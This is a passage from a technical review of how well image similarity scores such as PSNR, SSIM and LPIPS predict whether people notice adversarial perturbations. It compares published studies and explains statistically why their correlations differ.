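|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 80% | 39% | 24% | 43% | 61% |
| SSIM | 81% | 70% | 54% | 18% | 38% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92% | 64% | 78% | 82% | 20% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 90% | 77% | 88% | 66% | 11% |
| DISTS | 91% | 27% | 21% | 67% | 72% |

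(The PSNR row comes from L2, which is equivalent here. DISTS is a network-based score designed to tolerate small differences in texture.)

Before the PGD attack, LPIPS with AlexNet agreed with the raters more often than PSNR did. After it, PSNR agreed with them three times as often as LPIPS. Scores that use neural networks were not equally vulnerable. DISTS was the most robust to PGD of all the scores, while nearly all of WaDIQaM's correct choices became wrong.

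PGD can change each pixel value only within a limit, which also limits how far it can shift PSNR. It can therefore reverse PSNR's ranking of the two patches only where their scores were already nearly equal.

For the same reason, the share of reversals depends heavily on the images. Ghildyal and Liu repeated the PGD attack on two other collections at 256 × 256 pixels. On pairs from the PieAPP metric's test set with a preference above 85%, the attack reversed 6% of PSNR's correct rankings and 73% of those by LPIPS with AlexNet. On pairs from an image-compression contest, it reversed over 99% for both metrics. The percentages in the table are therefore not general failure rates.

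### Whether the changes were invisible

Ghildyal and Liu inspected the perturbed patches themselves and judged the changes imperceptible, but no raters checked the patches. For one further attack, stAdv, they cited a user study from 2018. The PGD attacks on LPIPS with AlexNet were faint, with an average root-mean-square change of 1.3 levels and an average PSNR of 46.8 dB.

The result can also hold if a careful viewer could spot the change. All five raters had preferred the same patch, and a change this small is unlikely to reverse a unanimous preference.

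The single-pixel attack is more doubtful. The paper's illustrated example has a root-mean-square change of 1.38 levels over the whole patch. If one pixel accounts for all of that, its three colour values changed by about 88 levels each. Many people might notice such a dot on a smooth background, although they might still prefer the same patch.

### Carrying an attack over to other scores

An attacker may not know which score a reader will compute. To test this, Ghildyal and Liu used stAdv, an attack that shifts pixels, against the AlexNet version of LPIPS. They kept 2,726 images that fooled LPIPS but looked unchanged to them, then computed the other scores on those images.

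The attack on LPIPS with AlexNet rarely reversed the rankings given by other scores. Among the examples that each score had initially ranked correctly, it reversed 4% for PSNR, 4% for SSIM and 6% for LPIPS with VGG. Adding 20 steps of PGD with the same target raised these shares to 12%, 26% and 43%. The two versions of LPIPS evidently share weaknesses that PSNR mostly lacks.

An ordinary attack on a classifier isn't designed to change any similarity score, so it should distort most scores less than these tests do. LPIPS is a partial exception if it uses the network under attack, as Bezirganyan found with VGG-16. Researchers who use one score inside an attack should at least report a different kind of score as well, because the second may not share the first one's weaknesses.

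### A better score for the worse image

Ghildyal and Liu also ran their PGD attack in reverse, perturbing the patch that raters had unanimously found less similar to the original in order to lower its LPIPS distance. In 60% of the examples that LPIPS with AlexNet had ranked correctly, that patch ended up with the lower distance of the two. The average root-mean-square change was again about 1.3 levels.

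This is direct evidence that a visibly damaged image can receive a misleadingly good LPIPS score. The raters had already seen the damage, and the faint change added later is unlikely to have repaired it. The experiment does not show how low an attacker could push LPIPS, since the worse patch only had to score lower than the other one.

An attack that limits SSIM or LPIPS can exploit the same weakness without a second step. Its search favours changes that fool the classifier with little effect on the score, including changes whose size the score underestimates. The reported score then partly restates the limit set for the attack, much as the PSNR of an FGSM image restates its perturbation budget.

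### Attacks with SSIM as their limit

Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the usual pixel norm with SSIM. Their program searches for a change that makes the classifier err, and penalizes changes that push SSIM's luminance or contrast-structure term below a set level. They tested it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs. All the classifiers had been trained to resist attacks.

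SSIM helped weed out ruined images. In one example, two attacks changed a handwritten 3 by nearly identical amounts in L1, L2 and L∞. The nearly unreadable version had an SSIM of 0.39, while the easily readable one had 0.58. On CIFAR-10, Hameed and György found that the subject stayed recognisable at an SSIM of about 0.7 or higher.

However, keeping an image recognisable is a much lower standard than keeping the changes unnoticed. The two researchers could see changes even among CIFAR-10 images with an SSIM of 0.95 or more. They judged the images themselves and recruited no raters, so the paper doesn't show how often other people would notice the changes.

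Their formula may explain part of the problem. It takes the mean and variance over the whole image, whereas standard SSIM takes them in small windows. Consider a greyscale picture whose brightness has a standard deviation of 60 levels, and add random noise with variance $v$. The contrast-structure term stays at 0.95 as long as

$$\frac{v}{3600+(3600+v)+58.5}=0.05,$$

which gives $v \approx 382$, a root-mean-square change of nearly 20 levels. PSNR would be only 22.3 dB. If the picture includes a flat sky, the noise there would be obvious, but the contrast of the rest of the picture would excuse it. Windowed SSIM would penalise the noisy sky heavily, so a limit of 0.95 on standard SSIM would be stricter in this case.

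In Laidlaw's first study, people noticed many of the changes made by attacks kept within an LPIPS limit of 1. Ghazanfari and colleagues later limited attacks with R-LPIPS, their hardened version of LPIPS, and called the resulting changes invisible, but they did not test this with human raters.

### Letting two scores choose the test images

Instead of waiting for an attack to expose a weakness, researchers can search for one deliberately. Wang and Simoncelli proposed a method for this in 2008, called maximum differentiation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop*, write it as

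$$\max_{x,\,y}\; f_1(x)-f_1(y)\quad\text{such that}\quad f_2(x)=f_2(y)=f_2(x_0).$$

The search starts from an image $x_0$ and holds one score, $f_2$, at its value for that image. Among all images with that value, it looks for the pair with the largest difference in the other score, $f_1$. People then compare the two images. If one looks much better, $f_2$ has missed a difference in quality, and if they look equally good, the difference in $f_1$ doesn't match what people see. The researchers repeat the search with the two scores swapped.

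The greyscale picture from the SSIM example is half flat sky and half foliage. Adding noise with a variance of 128 to either half alone gives the same PSNR, 30.1 dB. SSIM for the whole picture is about 0.98 if the noise is in the foliage and about 0.66 if it is in the sky. Most people would probably find the noisy sky much worse, which would count against PSNR, but only a test with observers can settle this. The real search also adjusts every pixel, so it can find pairs that nobody would think of making by hand.

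A few image pairs generated by maximum differentiation can reveal more about a score than thousands of similar images, because the search targets the strongest disagreement between two scores. The pairs show that a failure exists but not how often a normal attack would run into it, so the method complements measuring a score's correlation with human judgments on collected images but doesn't replace it.

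### When people set the limit

Zhang, Li and colleagues included human observers in their attack on four no-reference metrics, which rate an image's quality without comparing it to an original. They searched for changes that people could not see but that would greatly alter the predicted quality. They used L∞, SSIM, LPIPS and DISTS to approximate human vision during the search.

The team did not trust any of these four measures to predict what people can see. Two images at the same distance from an original can differ drastically in quality, so a safe limit would have to change from picture to picture. An attack with a hard limit also tends to change the image as much as the limit allows, which pushes it towards the point where people notice. The team therefore used each measure as a penalty instead of a limit and ran every attack at 32 strengths.

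Fifteen people then compared the results with the starting images, viewing each for one second with half a second of grey between them. An image counted as unnoticed if observers failed to tell it from the starting image 75% of the time. From the unnoticed images, the team picked the one with the largest change in predicted quality. Repeating this for every combination of twelve pictures, four targets and four stand-ins gave 192 images.

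On the starting images, the no-reference metrics had rank correlations with human ratings of 0.90 or higher. When Zhang, Li and colleagues added the attacked versions, the correlations dropped to between -0.18 and 0.24, even though nearly all pixel changes were smaller than 4 levels. Images made to fool one metric affected the other three much less, and the correlations for those three stayed between 0.61 and 0.98.

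This is stronger evidence that the changes were invisible than Ghildyal and Liu's study provides, although an image could count as "unnoticed" even if a quarter of the answers for it were "different". Many of the starting pictures, which came from LIVE, already had blur, noise or compression artefacts that could help to hide a further change. The attacks targeted other metrics, so the study didn't directly test whether SSIM or LPIPS can be fooled. It does offer a safe way to use a similarity score, in which the score guides the search and people decide which images pass.

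### Hardened scores

Several teams have tried to make similarity scores less sensitive to small perturbations. R-LPIPS (Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2023) keeps LPIPS's AlexNet unchanged and retrains only the channel weights. During training, an attack perturbs one of the two patches in each BAPPS example, and the weights are trained to match the raters' choice despite the perturbation.

Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, went further and built a new network with a mathematical guarantee. They restricted every layer so that the output can never change by more than the input does. For two images $x_1$ and $x_2$ and any perturbation $\delta$, the distance $d$ then satisfies

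$$|d(x_1,x_2)-d(x_1+\delta,x_2)|\le\|\delta\|_2 .$$

The network was trained to imitate DreamSim, a score that combines three large image networks and closely matches human judgments on the NIGHTS dataset.

In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) continued training CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, on images with perturbations of up to 4 levels. They then measured similarity by the angle between two images' feature vectors. They did the same with DINO, a network trained on images alone.

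The table shows how often each score picked the same image as people did, before and after hardening:

| Hardened score | Dataset | Agreement, before → after | Agreement under attack, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LPIPS (from LPIPS) | BAPPS | 69.8% → 69.2% | 59.9% → 62.4% |
| LipSim (from DreamSim) | NIGHTS | 96.2% → 85.6% | 0.9% → 72.2% |
| Robust CLIP | NIGHTS | 87.2% → 92.3% | 0.0% → 81.9% |
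| Robust CLIP | BAPPS | 68.2% → 74.1% | 0.0% → 26.8% |
| Robust DINO | NIGHTS | 90.2% → 90.9% | 1.1% → 72.2% |

(The attacks differ between papers, so the last column allows comparisons only within a row. The R-LPIPS figures are averages over six kinds of distortion. Robust CLIP here is the version with a ConvNeXt-B network and training on image labels.)

R-LPIPS kept nearly all of its agreement overall, but it lost the most, 3.6 percentage points, on the family of basic operations that includes noise. Its gain under attack was also small, and later tests were much harsher. Croce and colleagues perturbed the original instead of one of the altered patches, which shifts both distances at once, and they used a stronger attack. With a budget of only 4 levels, R-LPIPS's agreement on BAPPS fell from 72.8% to 7.0%. (An attack can push agreement below 50% because it steers the score towards the wrong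 answer.)

LipSim gained stability but lost more than ten percentage points of agreement with human judgments. Its guarantee also covers only very faint changes. Depending on the training setting, Ghazanfari and colleagues could guarantee a correct choice for 63% to 66% of the NIGHTS examples against any perturbation with an L2 norm of up to 0.14, but for only 11% to 23% at 0.42. Guo's observers could barely detect a change with an L2 norm of 1 in a brief glimpse, so the guarantee rules out some invisible manipulations but far from all.

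For CLIP, hardening improved agreement with people on both datasets. Croce and colleagues suggest that the extra training suppresses features that small perturbations can easily change, so the score relies more on shapes, as people do. The advantage on NIGHTS disappeared once they tuned both versions on that dataset's human choices. The tuned scores reached 95.4% without hardening and 95.0% with it.

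### Whether a hardened score still detects visible noise

In the tests of agreement, people judge which of two images is more similar to a third, not whether a change is visible. NIGHTS contains synthetic images that differ in pose, shape, colour or the number of objects, so a score can do very well on it and still be poor at detecting speckle.

Hardening a similarity score may stop it from overreacting to invisible changes but make it miss visible ones. The training teaches a network to ignore perturbations up to a fixed budget, on the assumption that people can't see them. But people noticed many attacks at 8 levels and some at 4, which a hardened score might also ignore.

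In one experiment on R-LPIPS, Ghazanfari and colleagues perturbed photographs with an L∞ budget of 0.05, about 13 levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. LPIPS rose above 0.5 for nearly all of them, while R-LPIPS stayed very low. They counted this as a success for R-LPIPS because they considered the changes nearly imperceptible, but they didn't ask raters, and the budget was well above 8 levels. The LPIPS values may have been too high, but R-LPIPS values near zero could be just as wrong.

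In Laidlaw's first study, LPIPS also matched human answers less well when it used networks trained to resist attacks. R-LPIPS, LipSim and robust CLIP use different networks, so these newer scores may do better. To find out, researchers would need to compare them with people's same-or-different answers on attacked images, including attacks that use the score being tested to limit how much the image changes.

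## Why the studies give different answers

Published correlations between similarity scores and human judgments of attacked images range from close to zero to above 0.95. The table compares the main studies. A positive value means that the score agrees with human judgments. Laidlaw's correlations are linear, and all the others are rank correlations.

| Study | What people did | Original shown | Attacks | Range of visibility | Unit of analysis | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
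|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fezza and colleagues | Graded the damage | Yes | 6 gradient attacks | Whole rating scale | 360 images | 0.958 | 0.939 | Not tested |
| Liu and colleagues | Graded the damage, or looked for it in a difference map | Yes | 12 attacks of five kinds | Almost the whole scale | 10,586 images | 0.885 | 0.827 | No result given |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Answered "same" or "different" | Yes | 7, including recolouring and warping | Three strengths per attack | 21 group averages | Not tested (L2: 0.88) | No figure given | 0.94 |
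| Sen and colleagues | Raised the strength until they saw a change | Yes | 2 attacks, 8 hand-made patterns | Threshold only | 10 patterns | 19 dB apart at equal visibility | Differs at equal visibility | Not tested |
| Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues | Answered "altered" or "not altered" | No | 4 black-box attacks on faces | Near chance to 97% correct | 24 group averages | Not tested (L2: 0.77) | 0.76 | Not tested |
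| Shaar and colleagues | Answered "original" or "modified" | No | 4 attacks | 43% to 89% detected | 4 group averages | -0.4 | -0.4 | 0.2 |
| *SCOOTER* | Rated realism | No | 6 that recolour or regenerate | One setting per attack | Images within one attack | At most 0.46 | At most 0.27 | At most 0.46 |

(The limits in the last row come from the best of 15 metrics on each attack. The figures for Shaar and colleagues follow from their averages for four attacks, which are too few to tell any of the three from zero.)

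No two rows in the table differ in only one respect. Laidlaw's study has the best result for LPIPS and *SCOOTER* has some of the worst, but they differ in every column that describes the study design. None of the studies reports how well LPIPS correlates with human judgments across individual images with small additive perturbations, which is the case that matters for most attack papers.

Some of the differences between the studies' results come from which images each study includes, whether it averages across them, and how many people rate each one. These differences would appear even if the scores and human vision worked identically in every study. The worked numbers below illustrate how large these effects can be, and are estimates for a particular study only where the text says so.

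### A narrower range of damage

Suppose a score has a linear correlation $r$ with human ratings over a whole dataset. Someone then keeps only images with similar scores, so that the standard deviation of the scores shrinks to a fraction $u$ of what it was. The new correlation is

$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}.$$

With $r = 0.94$, the score accounts for 0.94², or about 88%, of the variance in the ratings, and the other 12% is scatter around the line. Cutting the spread of scores to a quarter divides the variance the score accounts for by sixteen, from 0.884 to 0.055. The scatter stays at 0.116, so the score's typical error, measured in grades, doesn't change. But the score now accounts for only 0.055 out of 0.172, or 32%, of the variance, and the correlation falls to the square root of that, 0.57.

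The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with equal scatter everywhere. Real ratings break both assumptions near the top of the scale, where the line flattens and most people give the same grade.

The difference in range may explain much of the gap between the first two rows of the table. The FGSM budgets that Fezza and colleagues used span 46 dB, and those in Liu and colleagues' dataset span 24 dB. If the spread of PSNR values across the whole datasets differs in the same proportion, $u$ is about 0.52. Applying the formula to PSNR's linear correlation of 0.962 in the first study then gives 0.88, and Liu and colleagues measured 0.879.

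Such a close match is luck, because FGSM is only one attack in each dataset and the earlier study fitted a curve first. But it means that the range alone could explain the whole drop, without any effect from the greater variety of attacks. For SSIM, the same calculation gives 0.81, while the measured value was 0.748. The missing curve fit might explain the difference.

### Group averages and single images

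A correlation over all images combines two parts, one from differences between groups and one from differences inside them:

$$r_{\text{all}} = r_B\sqrt{b_x b_y} + r_W\sqrt{(1-b_x)(1-b_y)}.$$

Here $r_B$ is the correlation between the group averages, and $r_W$ is the correlation within the groups, after subtracting each group's average. The share of variance that lies between groups is $b_x$ for the scores and $b_y$ for the ratings.

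Suppose that $r_B$ is 0.94, that half of each variance lies between groups, and that scores and ratings are uncorrelated inside the groups. The second term is then zero and the first is 0.94 × 0.5, so the overall correlation is 0.47. Averaging hides the variation inside the groups, where the score does not predict the ratings. If the correlation inside the groups were 0.6 instead, the overall correlation would be 0.77, but the group averages would look the same.

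Laidlaw's 0.94 corresponds to $r_B$. The correlations in *SCOOTER* correspond to $r_W$, because the team computed them separately for each attack at a single setting. Both results could therefore hold for the same set of images. If the correlation were 0.94 between groups and 0.1 within them, with the same equal split, the correlation over all images would be 0.52.

The kind of agreement that matters depends on how the metric is used. An attack paper that compares two methods by their average LPIPS relies on the metric matching human judgments of the difference between groups of images. Someone deciding whether to post one protected portrait needs the metric to match human judgments of single images.

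### Few ratings per image

Human ratings are noisy, and noise lowers the correlation even for a perfect score. If $k$ people rate each image,

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_k}, \qquad R_k = \frac{k\,R_1}{1+(k-1)R_1}.$$

$R_1$ is the reliability of a single rating, the share of its variance that comes from real differences between images rather than from the rater's taste or attention. It equals the expected correlation between two people's ratings of the same images. $R_k$ is the reliability of an average of $k$ ratings, and $r_{\text{true}}$ is a metric's correlation with the average rating from a very large number of people.

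With a single-rating reliability of 0.3 and three ratings per image, the reliability of the mean rating, $R_3$, is 0.9 / 1.6, or 0.56. Its square root is 0.75, so a true correlation of 0.40 appears as 0.30. With 15 ratings per image, it would appear as 0.37.

Noise can therefore explain little of the difference between the studies with 15 or 18 raters per image. It matters more for *SCOOTER*, where the recolouring attack NCF has only 1.7 ratings per image on average. If the reliability there were also 0.3, correcting for noise would raise the best correlation on NCF from 0.149 to about 0.23. On AdvPP, which has ten ratings per image, the best correlation would rise only from 0.097 to 0.11, so both would still be weak.

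The reliability of human ratings also depends on the range of damage, because people readily agree that heavy noise looks worse than none. In the 2019 laboratory study, the MAD metric reached a linear correlation of 0.977 with the average of 18 ratings. Unless chance or the fitted curve inflated it, a correlation that high requires a single rating to have a reliability of at least 0.54. Ratings of barely visible changes would probably agree much less.

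The effects can also combine. If the true correlation is 0.94, cutting the spread of scores to a quarter lowers it to 0.57. Using three ratings per image, each with a reliability of 0.3, multiplies that by 0.75 and gives a measured correlation of 0.43, although neither the score nor human vision has changed.

### Different attacks and different questions

The variety of attacks clearly matters in some cases. PSNR misranked the FGSM image and the slightly warped GUAP image from APSD, and no statistical effect explains that error. It is less clear how much this variety lowers the overall correlation, because the study with more kinds of attack also had a narrower range of attack strengths. Liu and colleagues report no correlations for separate kinds of attack, but both datasets are public. A re-analysis could separate the two causes by taking only the gradient attacks from APSD, matching their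 range of PSNR to the 2019 images and comparing the correlations again.

The effect of recolouring is harder to isolate. It can't fully explain the low correlations in *SCOOTER*, because Laidlaw's seven attacks included one that shifts colours and one that moves pixels, and LPIPS still reached a correlation of 0.94. But only three of Laidlaw's 21 groups came from the recolouring attack, and those participants saw the original images.

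Metrics can still correlate with human judgments when people don't see the original image. Spetter-Goldstein's participants judged faces without seeing the originals, and their accuracy had rank correlations above 0.75 with both L2 and the SSIM-based distance. However, those attacks added noise, and the correlations come from group averages over a wide range of attack strengths.

The near-zero results appear where several conditions coincide: the images were recoloured or regenerated, raters did not see the original, each attack had only one strength, and the correlations were computed over single images. The question raters answered is probably an important part of the cause, because *SCOOTER* asked about realism, while the three scores measure fidelity to the original.

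Liu and colleagues also separate fidelity from realism, and they add that high pixel similarity implies that an image looks plausible. This is reasonable if the original looked plausible, so in that case a high fidelity score is some evidence of realism. But a convincingly recoloured car can have a very low PSNR, so a low score is hardly evidence that an image looks unrealistic.

*Hide and Seek* comes closest to directly testing the effect of seeing the original. Its user study has three groups of inspectors. The first group knows the target dataset fully and tries to spot the perturbation. The other two judge whether an image looks normal. One of them is shown three clean images from the same dataset before a set of 20 others, and the other has no reference.

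No study in the table collected people's answers to both questions about the same recoloured images, so the data can't separate the effect of recolouring from the effect of asking about realism. A direct test would use noisy and recoloured versions of the same photographs, at several strengths, and show the original to half of the raters. Each image would need the same number of ratings with and without the original.

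### What attack papers report now

Attack papers still commonly use the scores in place of human tests. *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), defines imperceptibility as how difficult it is for humans to detect a perturbation, and lists PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and the Fréchet distance as ways to evaluate it. Its opening example is an FGSM attack with a budget of 4 levels, whose perturbations it calls imperceptible. Many participants in the studies by Sen and by Redgrave and Czajka noticed changes of that strength.

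*Anti-I2V*, the image-protection paper from March 2026, uses SSIM and PSNR as its main measures of imperceptibility. Its method has an SSIM of 0.80 and a PSNR of 32.2 dB, while the best rival method has 0.86 and 33.7 dB. The paper attributes its lower values to colour changes that people notice less, but it reports no human test of this explanation.

The explanation about colour also covers only the first stage of the method, which adds noise to the two colour channels of the Lab colour space and leaves lightness unchanged. The second stage changes the coarse components of the red, green and blue channels. This will usually alter brightness as well, and people see coarse changes in brightness fairly easily.

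On the other hand, the paper's LPIPS of 0.200 may overstate how visible the perturbation is. According to the printed formula, the search rewards a larger LPIPS distance between the protected image and the original, so it may favour changes that LPIPS rates as more visible than people would. Only a test with people could show which of these effects is larger.

The October 2026 attack paper *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* reports nine measures because individual measures can disagree. Six compare an image with its original, two rate the attacked image alone, and one compares whole collections of images. Among the seven unmodified attacks in the main comparison, OPS has the best score on NIQE, a measure of naturalness that needs no original, but the worst on MS-SSIM. The paper includes no direct human judgments and describes human studies as the natural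 next step.

Using nine measures reduces the effect of an odd result from any one of them, but they can all have the same weakness, and none can be converted into the percentage of people who would notice the changes. The researchers also chose the strength of the main setting for each attack by maximising these measures on the same 1,000 images used for the final results. The reported gains are therefore probably somewhat too large, and a separate set of images would give a fairer estimate.

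The paper's comparison of attacks at equal success rates is more useful. PGD looks cleaner than stronger attacks at a budget of 16 levels, but it fools the tested models only 32% of the time. The momentum attack MI-FGSM (called MIM above) needs a budget of 22 levels to succeed about half the time, while the stronger MDCSMEF needs only 6. Comparing attacks at one budget hides this difference. Having people rate images at matched success rates would show whether the stronger attack is also harder to notice.

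Some recent attack papers do ask people. Zhao and colleagues and Shaar and colleagues both ran detection tests in 2026, although with small groups.

### Interpreting a PSNR of 29.5 dB

*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* reports a PSNR of 29.5 dB for STMI, its modified version of the momentum attack, compared with 26.9 dB for the ordinary version, both at a budget of 16 levels. These values correspond to root-mean-square changes of about 8.6 and 11.5 levels. Both versions spread fine changes over the same photographs, and PSNR has matched human judgments best in comparisons of this kind, so the modified attack is probably harder to see.

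At 29.5 dB, the perturbation is probably still visible to someone who can compare the image with the original. Sen's participants first noticed FGSM on the panda at 36.1 dB and PGD on the macaw at 42.0 dB, and 29.5 dB is much more distortion than either. But they didn't notice the hand-made pattern covering the whole panda until PSNR fell to 28.6 dB. For an unfamiliar kind of perturbation, a PSNR of 29.5 dB would therefore not be enough to tell whether people could see it.

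The LPIPS values, both computed with the same program and network, support the same ranking, with 0.198 for the modified attack and 0.289 for the ordinary one. *Anti-I2V* reports a nearly identical 0.200, but for a different kind of change in different pictures, so the similar values don't mean that people would notice its attack and the modified one equally often.

### What a validation study should report

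Readers need to know what the observers had to decide and what they saw, including whether the original was visible, for how long, and from what distance. Tests of visibility also need unaltered images as controls, to measure how often observers report changes that aren't there.

The study should report correlations both within each attack setting and over all images, along with the spread of the scores, the number of ratings per image and the reliability of those ratings. Readers could then use the formulas above to judge whether a low correlation comes from a bad score or from a narrow and noisy sample. A separate result for barely visible changes would be especially useful.

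Studies should report a correlation together with an error in units people can interpret. Fezza and colleagues report an outlier ratio, which is usually the share of images whose predicted rating differs from the average human rating by more than the uncertainty in that average. For PSNR it was 13.8%, or about 50 of the 360 images, even though the rank correlation was 0.958. A separate curve for each attack, showing what share of people noticed the change at each score, would be even more practical. Others could use the curve only if the study also named the software, the network behind LPIPS, the image size and the treatment of colour.

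Screening also matters, particularly for colour attacks, because including people who can't see certain colours would make a recolouring attack look less noticeable than it is. *SCOOTER* recruited through Prolific and used the site's filter for self-reported colour blindness, but 46 of the 322 people invited to its three colour experiments still failed a short colour-vision test. Another 45 failed a check that they understood the task. The analysis should also allow for differences between people and between photographs, because 50 answers from one person are not 50 independent observations.

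Finally, a claim that people can't see a perturbation needs enough answers to rule out a meaningful difference. Suppose observers call 5% of identical pairs different, and a study aims to show that an attack raises this rate by less than 5 percentage points. If the attack is truly invisible, the number of answers needed for each kind of pair is about

$$n = \frac{2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 \times (1.645+1.282)^2}{0.05^2} \approx 326.$$

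The two numbers in brackets set a 5% risk of wrongly passing an attack that raises the rate by the full 5 points, and a 90% chance of passing an invisible one. The study would need about 330 attacked pairs and 330 identical pairs if every answer were independent, and more if people or photographs were repeated.
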